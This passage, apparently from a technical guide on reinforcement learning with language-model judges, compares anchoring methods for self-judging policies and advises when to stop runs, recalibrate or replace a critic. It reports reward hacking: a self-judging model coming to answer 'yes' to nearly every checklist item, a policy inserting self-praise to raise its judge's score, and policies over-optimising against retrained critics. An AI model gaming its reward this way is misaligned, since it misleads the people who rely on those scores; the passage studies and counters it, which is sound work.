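| The policy itself, without anchors | 400 | 55.1% |
| The policy itself, with labelled examples and a penalty | 100 | 75.56% |
| The same, plus the policy's recent answers | 100 | 76.27% |
| The same, with eight votes per item instead of three | 100 | 77.02% |
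| GPT-OSS-20B | 200 | 82.41% |

Using the frozen copy as the judge neither improved nor harmed the policy. When the same model kept training while judging, it did serious damage because it came to answer "yes" to nearly every checklist item. Dash and colleagues stopped this by also training the model on checklist items with known answers and penalising "yes" votes on answers that had failed some part of the checklist. The anchored versions differed by less than the benchmark's standard error of about 1.8 points, so the results don't establish which anchor matters most. The labels for the policy's recent answers came from the model's own votes, so only the known answers added outside information. Even the best anchored version scored well below a policy trained with an outside judge, though it had also trained for fewer steps.

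The anchor does not have to cover every answer. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a policy learned to insert praise for itself to raise the judge's score. One countermeasure used fixed rules, which self-praise could not affect, to decide part of the reward. Having correct answers to a tenth of the prompts was enough to stabilize Rentschler and Roberts's self-judging policy.

Another language model is a weaker check on the critic than a program, a reference source or a person, because it can make the same mistakes as the critic. Li and colleagues acknowledge that if their reward model is biased, training may push the critic toward that bias. Kim and colleagues rescored 800 revisions with Claude Opus 4.8, which picked the same best candidate as GPT-OSS-120B on 89.5% of prompts. This agreement makes it less likely that the results reflect a quirk of one judge, but two models can still favour the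 same faults.

### When to stop, change prompts, recalibrate or replace the critic

If true accuracy falls at two checks in a row while the judge's reward rises, the team should stop the run and go back to the checkpoint with the highest true accuracy. Restarting from there with the same judge and settings would probably repeat the failure.

If most groups are uniform and the labels confirm that the accepted answers are right, the team should ask people to compare some of the tied answers. If people can't say which is better either, the policy needs harder prompts or training is complete. If they can, the judge needs sharper criteria. The prompt in *When the Critic Falls Behind* suggests how to write them. It includes reports of failed and successful runs, prioritizes failures that no existing criterion caught, and asks for criteria on which the two kinds of run would get different verdicts.

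Recalibration is enough if the judge still ranks new answers correctly but its scores have shifted. In *Unlocking the Critic* (2026), a frozen critic's AUC stayed flat in nearly all runs as the policies changed, while the best cut-off between accepting and rejecting moved between 0.33 and 0.64. Its ranking got significantly worse in only one run, where the policy had almost stopped finishing its answers. The critic was apparently a value function, not a language model, so a language-model judge may behave differently. With GRPO, a shift in scores matters mainly when the judge applies a cut-off or the reward combines several scores.

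The team should retrain or replace the critic if its ranking of new answers gets worse or its false-positive rate climbs. Retraining a preference model takes a fair number of labels. Gao and colleagues saw almost no improvement over chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, though a model that already works may need fewer to adapt. The policy may also soon over-optimise against the new critic. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), each update brought a simple preference model back into line with expert scores, but the policy over-optimised against it again within 200 steps. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that repeated retraining slows over-optimisation but brings smaller gains each round.

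Before a new critic goes into use, it should pass every case that earlier critics got wrong. *Reward Engine* (2026) applies this rule to repaired rewards, much as programmers rerun old tests after fixing a bug, and then freezes the reward while it is in use. The old and new critics should also score the same batch of the policy's answers at the changeover. Otherwise, a jump in average reward could come from the new critic being more lenient, and we could no longer tell from the log whether the policy had improved.
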